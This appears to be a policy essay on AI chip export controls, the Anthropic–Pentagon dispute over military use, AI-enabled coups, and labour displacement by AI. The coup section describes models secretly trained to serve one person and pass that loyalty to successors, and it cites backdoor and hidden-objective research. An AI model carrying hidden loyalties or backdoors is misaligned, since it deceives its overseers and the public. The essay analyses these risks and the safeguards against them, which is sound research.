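American export controls affect both competition and misuse, although neither is their main purpose. According to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China to keep its lead. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally avoid much of the ban by renting the same chips in other countries. Parekh reports that Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips this way, and that this access was vital to training Kimi K3. In July, the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

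A new rule closes most of this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to provide advanced chips for data centres that sell significant computing power to companies based in China. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to Parekh.

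The controls have left China far behind in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted cooling units on satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They concluded that the chips then running had about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

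SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power as the Chinese site. Even at the top of the range, the Chinese site would have an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips, the main type at the site, by the end of March 2026. Epoch counts each 910C as 0.76 of an H100, so all of them together would equal about 690,000 H100s, roughly three-fifths of Colossus 2. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

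Inside China, though, the controls have made the chip market more competitive. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) covers the first half of 2026. Nvidia's shipments in China fell by 44 per cent from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 chips to 572,000, and nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers that IDC follows grew. As a result, China's market scores about a third as much on the index as the world market. But the shares count chips without accounting for how powerful they are, and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Nvidia still led in the most demanding work.

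Elsewhere the controls favour large American companies. The new rule exempts many buyers headquartered in the United States from the licence requirement in the five additional countries, as long as the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to keep chips away from China, because the government can supervise American companies more easily. But it also protects the companies that already dominate cloud computing.

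The controls could also weaken open-weight models, since the best of them come from companies that relied on American technology. Those companies are also losing the ability to use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, because Anthropic and OpenAI have policed it much more strictly since September. DeepSeek's researchers thought the gap with American models could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible. A longer gap would give defenders more time before criminals got each new hacking ability. It would also give OpenAI and Anthropic more time to charge high prices, and to use their lead in research, before a free alternative appeared.

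Chip controls are a crude way to limit misuse because they depend on where a company is based, not on what its model can do. A Chinese developer that removes hacking material from its training data faces the same restrictions as one that adds more. The new rule does not stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model, but a Brazilian hospital group that wants advanced chips to read X-rays must now wait for its supplier to get a US government licence.

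## The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute over military use

Anthropic would not let the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In 2026 the department used its position as a customer against Anthropic. It stopped buying Claude and also tried to stop its contractors from doing any business with the company.

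### The two limits

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than the commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out the two uses that later caused the dispute.

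These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model already running on the department's systems. Claude's training also makes it refuse some requests, and this separate limit became important in court.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible forms of it that existing law was not written to address. For example, agencies can lawfully buy many kinds of personal data from brokers. Analysts would need years to turn this data into a profile of every American, but an AI might do it cheaply.

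The department denied wanting either use. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, department spokesman Sean Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's terms would have restricted the department little, and the disagreement was about who decides which uses are allowed. But a limit to "lawful" uses is weaker than it sounds, because no American statute bans autonomous weapons. The department's directive calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but a defence secretary can rewrite it.

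### Sanctions and lawsuits

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be declared a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

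Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences. The company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

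Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said its contract and technical safeguards would prevent domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei told his staff that these safeguards were "safety theater". Elon Musk's xAI also accepted all lawful uses. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Claude, and that its technology chief, Emil Michael, praised ChatGPT and xAI's Grok as replacements.

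Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the label under an older procurement law | The label under a 2018 supply-chain law |
| Emergency request | Granted on 26 March | Refused on 8 April |
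| Main ruling | Mostly for Anthropic, 27 August | For the department by 2–1, 25 September |
| Central finding | The government had punished Anthropic for criticising it | The department had good enough grounds to see a security risk |

Lin relied heavily on the government's conduct. Michael had written a four-page memo calling Anthropic a hostile company that might disable Claude during a war. Two days later he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. The government then dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. It also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

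The appeals court deferred more to the department and upheld its supply chain risk label on Anthropic. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions on regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

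The evidence of retaliation seems strong, particularly the email. A department that really feared sabotage would be unlikely to have been finishing a contract with the company it suspected. The majority's point about refusals is a better reason for choosing another supplier than for labelling this one a security risk. In the best-documented case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

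On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request. For now, the two rulings seem to leave in place the division MeriTalk described in April, under which contractors may not use Claude in Pentagon work but may use it elsewhere, and other federal agencies may buy it. The government has not consistently treated Anthropic as a threat. Officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, then its strongest model, within weeks of imposing the label, and Amodei signed the White House accord four days after the appeals court's ruling.

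### What it costs to refuse

Procurement can make suppliers more careful, but here the department used it to remove a safety limit. The argument from market incentives assumes that companies will be penalized for failures, but Anthropic was penalized for imposing the limit.

Losing the contract, worth at most $100 million a year, would have been an ordinary market penalty, and Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked. The wider measures put perhaps 20 times that amount at risk, if "multiple billions" means about $2 billion.

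Suppose that keeping its limits is worth $500 million a year to a supplier, because staff and customers trust it more. If refusal costs only the $100 million contract, the supplier refuses. If refusal also brings a $2 billion sanction, it gives in. Courts can restore the first result, but only if they are reliable. Let *c* be the chance that a court blocks the sanction before it does any damage. A supplier that cares only about money refuses when

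500 > 100 + 2,000 × (1 − *c*),

which requires *c* to be above 80 per cent. After one ruling in each direction, few companies could be that confident.

Anthropic did refuse, and the government argued that the company had not suffered much because its valuation had risen. Lin answered that her injunction had prevented most of the damage. A smaller company might not have survived long enough to get one. The label can also do harm beyond what it legally requires. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, which would be simpler than keeping Claude out of one part of a business.

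Competition makes a supplier's refusal less effective. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, and the department now buys from several companies. That is sensible for a customer, but it means one company's refusal only causes a delay. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) compares the dispute with Project Maven, a military programme for analysing drone footage. After its staff protested, Google decided in 2018 not to renew its Maven contract. Palantir took over much of the work, and its Maven system later ran on Claude.

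Refusal has worked better where no rival stepped in. From about 2011, drug companies stopped selling American prisons the drugs used in lethal injections, and the European Union restricted exports of some of them. Several states had to postpone executions, though some found secret suppliers or changed their method. AI companies would find it harder to keep refusing, because agreeing with each other to turn down military work could break antitrust law, as could agreeing to slow development.

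### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations, and said that the president and the American people should decide such matters, not "unelected tech executives". This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. If one supplier can forbid autonomous weapons, another can forbid missile defence or aid to an ally, and defence policy would then depend on which company had the best model that year.

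Supplier restrictions also create uncertainty in wartime, and no commander would want to call a company for an exception during an attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Michael said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions, but that officials would have to call the company in real time to ask for one.

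This is a good argument against letting a company approve individual operations, but a weaker one against fixed terms that both sides know in advance. The department had accepted these terms for two years and could have changed supplier without punishing anyone. Amodei offered to help with the change.

The argument also assumes that elected representatives have set the limits, but Congress had not voted on either of the two uses. One cabinet member wanted to settle the question by contract, in negotiations the public learned about mainly because they broke down. The case for democratic control therefore supports legislation more than it supports a secretary's power to punish a company that disagrees. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon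 Label* (2026).

Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal can be a useful check. The maker of a model often knows better than its users where it fails, just as an ammunition maker knows the temperature at which its rounds become unsafe. A refusal can also start a public debate that would otherwise happen in secret or not at all. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic even as OpenAI took over Anthropic's work.

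The value of a refusal depends on the company's judgement, and a company can change its mind when it needs money. Anthropic had already given up its promise to pause training unilaterally. A law against mass surveillance with AI would bind every supplier and every administration, which a clause in Anthropic's contract could not do.

### How AI could help someone seize power

Weapons that need no soldiers and surveillance that needs few analysts would also help a leader who wanted to stay in office illegally. There is no evidence that the department wanted Claude for that. But *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, argues that AI could remove one of the oldest obstacles to seizing power, the need for other people's help.

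In August 1991 a coup by hardliners in the Soviet government collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Coups need soldiers to hold buildings, officials to pass on orders and engineers to keep communications running, and any of them may refuse, stall or warn the other side. If AI systems did this work, a would-be dictator would need the cooperation of far fewer people. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen.

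1. A head of state or company chief replaces people with AI systems that are openly loyal to that one person. Soldiers swear an oath to the constitution, but a military AI might simply obey whoever is at the top of the chain of command.
2. Someone at an AI company secretly trains a model to serve them. If that model helps build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on, and governments may later install those successors in armies and ministries without knowing.
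3. A few people get exclusive use of models far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion. An AI company's leaders could be in this position before they release a model, and so could officials with access to a secret government project.

Researchers have tested a simple version of the hidden loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But in a later experiment at Anthropic, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), three of four teams discovered the hidden objective a model had been trained to pursue. The team that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data, and an army that can only send questions to a supplier's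 model would be in the same position.

### Safeguards and objections

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies and governments to agree on rules against using AI to seize power, and to build those rules into the models. A military AI should refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. Auditors should check models for hidden loyalties, and strong security should prevent insiders from tampering with training. Companies should tell outsiders what their best models can do and share powerful abilities among several bodies, so that the executive does not have much better AI than legislators and courts. Governments should also buy from several suppliers, so that one corrupted model cannot control everything.

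The Pentagon dispute complicates two of these proposals. The appeals court treated Claude's built-in refusals as part of the evidence that it was a security risk. A defense secretary who wanted an obedient military AI could say the same of a model trained to refuse illegal orders. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling has widened what can count as a supply-chain risk. Buying from several suppliers protects against a hidden loyalty in one model, but it also lets a government drop any company that insists on limits. Both proposals would work better if a law required every supplier to build in the same refusals.

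Armed forces may not give AI systems enough control for these concerns to matter, since commanders distrust unreliable machines and a coup has to work the first time. Davidson and colleagues answer that military competition will push armies to automate, and that past coups have succeeded with small forces when the rest of the army did not intervene. A leader might therefore need to automate only a few units, along with the surveillance that warns of resistance. Today's models are probably not reliable enough, but armies choose equipment and write rules years before they depend on them.

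One objection to the worry that AI could help a would-be dictator seize power is that opponents would have AI too. This objection is strong when several companies and open-weight models are close to the frontier, but weaker if one group gets months ahead during very fast progress. Having AI also would not help opponents much against a government that already owns the weapons.

The safeguards could also cause harm. Suppose two candidates each claim to have won an election, and both order the army's AI to secure the capital. A model trained to refuse illegal orders has to decide which of them is president, or refuse both and leave the capital undefended. A model that can refuse to take part in a coup could also refuse a lawful order by mistake, which would leave people with less control over a weapon. Human soldiers make such mistakes too, but copies of the same model could all make the same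 mistake at once.

Leaders have also weakened democracies without a coup or AI, by packing courts and taking over broadcasters. Such leaders still need judges, officials and police to cooperate, so these cases don't refute the argument. But safeguards designed to detect a sudden takeover could miss a slow one in which each step looks legal.

### What the military exclusion leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor had good reasons to exclude military AI from their argument, because armies do not go bankrupt and weapons seldom harm the people who buy them. Europe's main AI law also excludes defence entirely, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

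The exclusion does little to weaken the theory for most everyday products, since questions such as whether a robotaxi stops at roadworks don't involve the army. But it leaves out much of the problem of concentrated power. The state is the only organisation that can already use force on a national scale, and more competition in chips or chatbots would not give citizens an army to rival it.

The boundary between military and civilian AI is also hard to maintain. The Pentagon buys versions of the same models that companies use, from the same suppliers. A dispute about weapons led the Treasury and the State Department to drop Claude and worried more than 100 businesses. Two of the three routes to a coup, a hidden loyalty and a secret lead, can begin inside a civilian AI company long before an army buys anything.

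The dispute also weakens the civilian half of the theory, which relies on government to correct market failures. A government that can threaten a company with ruin for keeping a safety limit may not always use that power to make AI safer. In this case only the courts constrained the government, and their rulings conflicted. Congress could narrow the supply-chain laws to cover only real sabotage, and it could legislate directly on surveillance and autonomous weapons. An independent official with access to classified systems, such as an inspector general, would then have to check that the armed forces obeyed, because neither customers nor the press can see what happens inside those systems.

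## An economy that no longer needs human labour

Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI could do most of the work, ordinary market incentives would reduce that need. Customers and investors would reward a company for replacing its staff to cut costs, so the need for people could shrink even if the AI never malfunctioned.

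### Losing influence without a rebellion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of this danger. It describes two ways in which people keep economies and states working in their interest: deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and a side effect of being needed. For example, shops sell coffee that ordinary people like because those people have wages to spend, and they have wages because someone needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues think this side effect may matter more than deliberate action, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

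They expect people to lose both kinds of influence roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more tasks. Unlike a trained worker, it can be copied in minutes.
2. Companies that keep people in those tasks lose business to companies that don't. Governments and armies face similar pressure from rival states.
3. Wages become a smaller share of income. Strikes lose their force, and businesses produce less for workers and more for whoever now has the money.
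4. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI companies and need fewer people to staff offices, courts and police forces. Ignoring citizens costs them less.
5. Companies spend some of their new wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, which speeds up the replacement.
6. People may still vote, but they can no longer direct resources or change the arrangement.

This outcome can occur even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks, so better alignment of individual systems would not prevent it. It is a loss of control in the broader sense that Chin and colleagues use, and they add that control is always relative to someone. For example, a company's owners may gain control over their business while its former workers lose control over their lives.

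In a milder version of the scenario, people might grow richer but steadily lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more productive than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

Dependence on AI would not by itself make either version a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. A city that relies on AI to run its buses still has control if its council can change the routes or cancel the contract.

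### States that live on oil

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government gets most of its income from a natural resource. Such a government can pay its army and its supporters without taxing many people, so it gains less from the schools, courts and roads that make people productive. Many resource-rich countries have ended up poorer and worse governed than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse.

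Drago and Laine expect AI to create the same incentives. Companies would first stop hiring junior staff, then replace managers, and in some cases eventually do without human executives. Hiring of young workers has fallen, which fits the first stage, but economists still disagree about the cause. Governments would then rely on taxes from AI companies and get no return on money spent educating citizens.

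Labour has received about 60 per cent of American income for more than a century. If the government taxed wages at 30 per cent and income from capital at 10 per cent, it would depend on wages for about 82 per cent of the revenue from these two taxes. If labour's share of income then fell to 10 per cent while total income and the tax rates stayed the same, wages would provide only 25 per cent of that revenue.

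| | Labour's share is 60% | Labour's share is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | 18 | 3 |
| Tax from capital | 4 | 9 |
| Total revenue | 22 | 12 |
| Part of revenue that comes from wages | 82% | 25% |

The labour tax base falls to a sixth of its former size. The government could recover all the lost revenue by raising the tax on capital to about 21 per cent, but it would then get 86 per cent of its money from the owners of capital. Workers would lose much of their influence over the government as a result.

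Total income would probably grow, because companies would adopt AI to produce more. If it grew sixfold, workers would together earn as much as before, even if their share fell from 60 to 10 per cent. Sixfold growth would take about 19 years at 10 per cent a year and about 61 years at 3 per cent. Growth could therefore prevent poverty without restoring workers' influence.

### What the comparison with oil misses

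Oil does not determine how a government treats its people. Drago and Laine themselves cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s. Each then spent decades under one autocrat and later earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Some writing on AI ignores this variation. For example, *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI use, wrongly lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among countries where most people live in abject poverty.

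Eibl and Hertog think rulers in countries such as Oman built welfare states because they feared revolt. This supports the theory that governments respond to people who have leverage over them, but it also shows that the leverage need not be economic. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless.

Resource-rich democracies are a bigger problem for the analogy. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and Australia, Chile and Botswana have also combined large mineral exports with elected governments. Norway and Botswana were democracies before their oil or diamonds brought in much money. Drago and Laine cite research that found most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already fairly democratic did not. The United States and Europe would already be established democracies when advanced AI arrived,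 so Norway may be a better guide to their future than Equatorial Guinea.

Scholars also dispute the resource curse itself. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Other researchers answered that the effect appeared only after governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. The curse also has an economic version, in which oil and gas crowd out manufacturing. Frankel (2026) argues in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse* that the experience of the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support this version.

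The comparison with oil understates the danger in some ways, though. Oil gave Norway's government another source of money, but it did not replace Norwegian nurses, teachers or soldiers, and about 70 per cent of state revenue still comes from elsewhere. Labour-replacing AI would provide money and also do these workers' jobs. Norway's success is therefore good evidence that a democracy can manage a windfall, but weaker evidence that it would survive if its citizens could no longer exert pressure by withholding their labour. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries.

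### Whether AI will replace most workers

Both theories depend on AI replacing labour broadly, not just in a few professions. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that current methods are unlikely to make AI reliable and consistent enough for this. That argument is becoming harder to defend for work done on a computer, now that AI is speeding up AI research. It is more reasonable for physical work, where Drago and Laine also expect slower progress.

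Even very capable AI might leave labour with a large share of income. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the value of a task tends to drop once machines can do it, and people move to tasks that machines can't do. Suppose a family spends $60 a week on things that AI learns to make and $40 on things that only people can provide. If the price of the AI-made things falls by 90 per cent and the family buys twice as much of them, it spends $12 on them and has $88 left for what only people can provide. Something like this happened with farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2 per cent today.

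The mechanism works only while people still do some work better than AI, or customers want a person to do it. In simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. If AI remains unable to do some tasks, wages fall and later recover. Rising wages in the next few years would therefore not show whether a collapse will follow. Matthew Barnett, whom Drago and Laine quote, puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence level by 2045 at one in three, though this is a personal guess about an economy nobody has observed.

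### Human work as the control of AI

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast a different future, in which a growing share of human work consists of controlling AI. They draw on the history of factories, where people once made things by hand and now mostly program machines, monitor them and deal with breakdowns. Workers would also spend more time specifying what they want an AI to do, which is hard, just as it is when outsourcing a software project. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to drive most of this change.

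The sociologist Karen Levy has shown that truck drivers also inspect the vehicle, secure the load, make repairs and deal with customers, and she expects these tasks to be much harder to automate than driving on a highway. This is good evidence that automating the main task in a job doesn't abolish the job, but weaker evidence of how many drivers a company would still employ.

Judging by costs, people could stay in charge even if most of them were no longer employed. Drago and Laine imagine an AI that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. Suppose a company has 100 such employees at $50,000 each and spends another $3.3 million on everything else.

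| | Labour and AI | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 employees | $5 million | $8.3 million |
| AI supervised by 5 people | $1.25 million | $4.55 million |
| AI alone | $1 million | $4.3 million |

A company that keeps all 100 employees has costs 93 per cent higher than a fully automated rival and will probably fail. One that keeps five supervisors has costs about 6 per cent higher, and the supervisors pay for themselves if they prevent more than $250,000 of mistakes a year. Competition therefore puts much more pressure on companies to automate most jobs than to remove the last few supervisors. On these figures, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about control even if 95 of the 100 workers had to find other work.

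But supervisors add delay as well as cost. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee closely. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that companies will always be tempted to let AI handle larger tasks from start to finish, but think the added danger will deter them. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to doubt this, because OpenAI did not use a monitor it already had.

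AI may also take over the work of controlling AI. METR has already used AI agents to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour having AI oversee AI. Both practices are sensible, but they leave fewer people whose job is to supervise AI.

They base their forecast on the belief that people working with AI will seldom do much worse than AI alone. They acknowledge an exception in chess, where a human partner can now do little better than defer to the machine, but expect few real tasks to be like that. Trials could test this for each job by comparing AI alone with AI under a skilled supervisor. If supervisors stopped improving the results in medicine, law or management, companies would have no commercial reason to keep them.

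### Whether voters would act in time

People who expect AI to take their jobs may resist before it does. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in gradual scenarios each loss of influence leads to another and societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise in response to what they think AI will do, so the worst disruption may be a political conflict that begins before the technology is ready.

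Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their wealth to shape policy and opinion, and that using one institution to repair another can weaken the first. For example, a state that supports people who have lost their wages gains economic power over them just as they lose theirs over it. This shows that resistance could fail, but not that it probably would. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, offers the simplest reply, that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

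American history suggests that voters get help fastest when a loss is sudden. In March 2020 Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief package within weeks of the pandemic closing workplaces. Competition from Chinese imports eliminated an estimated 2 million jobs or more between 1999 and 2011, but the losses were gradual and concentrated in particular towns, and federal help for those workers remained small. Legislators could therefore have less reason to respond to slow automation, even though they would have more time. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* warns that the damage to institutions may already be deep by the time displacement shows up in tax receipts or political anger.

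Voters could watch for signs that appear before unemployment rises. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national income separately from labour's and capital's. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. A steady rise in the corporate tax share towards Norway's oil share would be a warning, even if unemployment remained low.

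People can have political influence without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote in large numbers. But those votes count because officials, judges and soldiers carry out election results. If AI did that work under the control of a few people, a government could more easily ignore the results. AI could make coups easier for the same reason. Keeping people in the army, the police and the courts may therefore protect voters more than keeping them in every office and warehouse.

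### Taxing machines as heavily as workers

Many tax systems encourage employers to automate. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25.5 to 33.5 per cent, but equipment and software at about 5 per cent. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 before tax and software that does the same job costs $55,000. With a 30 per cent tax on labour and 5 per cent on software, the employer pays $65,000 for the worker and $57,750 for the software, and so automates even though the software costs more before tax. If both taxes were 20 per cent, the worker would cost $60,000 and the software $66,000, so the employer would keep the worker.

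*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) summarises Acemoglu's argument that too much AI development aims at "so-so automation", which is good enough to replace workers but hardly raises productivity, and too little aims at helping people do their work. Taxing AI and labour equally would discourage so-so automation, but it would do little against AI that costs $10,000, because the employer would still be choosing between $12,000 for the AI and $60,000 for a worker after tax.

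The evidence for equal taxation comes from an economic model rather than from a country that has tried it. In that model, the best mix of taxes would raise American employment by about 4 per cent and labour's share of income by less than one percentage point. Those gains would make the reform worthwhile today, but they are far too small to offset a fall in labour's share from 60 per cent to 10 per cent.

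A heavier tax on AI could pay for income support. *Position* calls for governments to introduce one now, before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. Early action makes sense because workers still have influence and AI companies will be harder to tax once they are richer. But a later government could repeal the tax or spend the money on something else. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies have a reason to evade measures that sacrifice economic value, and that such measures may leave the countries that protect their people least with the most powerful economies. They therefore regard limits on AI's influence as stopgaps unless many countries adopt them.

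### Research that helps workers

Some economists want to change the technology itself. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argue that markets choose badly when a technology could develop in competing directions. Once automation is ahead, it attracts more investment, and technologies that would create new tasks for people fall further behind. The largest AI investors also have business models closely linked to automation. In a Stanford HAI article, Erik Brynjolfsson says that automating work and assisting workers can both be profitable, but that technologists and managers emphasise automation too much.

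*Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) proposes a research programme to correct this. Its first goal is "white box agents", which would show users their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps so that users could step in partway through a task. Coding agents partly work this way already, because they write source code that a programmer can read and change. If they had produced only finished programs in machine code, the paper argues, programmers could have accepted or rejected the result but not worked on it, and the agents would have replaced programmers instead of making them more productive.

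To build similar agents for law or medicine, researchers would need step-by-step records of how professionals do their work. Companies are already collecting such records, often to automate the same jobs. Meta, for instance, has recorded its employees' keystrokes to train AI. Public money for white box agents could therefore help automation too, unless funders restricted how companies used the data.

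There is little evidence yet that this kind of research changes what companies build. Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, found few signs that the principles of human-centred AI had reached patents or products. Unger and Narayanan, who favour a bottom-up, market-driven approach, say that a small but growing number of businesses are turning to collaborative AI after disappointing attempts at full automation. If those businesses do well, others will copy them without much public support. But if full automation becomes cheaper and more reliable, research alone is unlikely to stop companies from choosing it.

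Solar power shows that governments can redirect a technology. Public research and subsidies in several countries helped create a market for panels while they were still expensive, and prices then fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s. But solar panels only had to become cheaper than coal and gas, whereas AI that assists workers would have to stay competitive with AI that keeps getting better at working alone.

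*Steering Technological Progress*, by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, suggests that steering technology towards workers becomes more valuable as progress starts to reduce the value of labour, especially where the welfare system is inefficient. Past a certain point in their model, steering becomes less effective, and governments should put more effort into redistribution. Funding research that assists workers is therefore a reasonable policy for now, but a government that relied on it alone would have no other policy ready if labour lost most of its value.

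### Sharing the ownership of capital

If most income goes to capital, people could live on returns from capital they own. In the earlier example, labour's share of income falls by 50 percentage points and capital's rises to 90 per cent. To replace the lost wages, ordinary people would need to own an additional 56 per cent or so of all capital (50/90). That is far more than any democracy has tried to redistribute in peacetime. Drago and Laine cite the historian Walter Scheidel's conclusion that the great reductions in inequality came from war, revolution, state collapse and plague, not from deliberate political choice.

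A fund that started early could build a stake without confiscating anything. Norway aims to spend about 3 per cent of its oil fund a year, which on $300,000 per person comes to $9,000. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it did not reduce overall employment. Because these policies have long records, the evidence for shared ownership is better than the evidence for equal taxation or for steering research.

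Alaska's experience also shows the weakness of a payment that politicians control. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor cut the dividend by about half. Shares held in people's own names would be harder to take back, but people who needed money could sell them, and ownership would become concentrated again.

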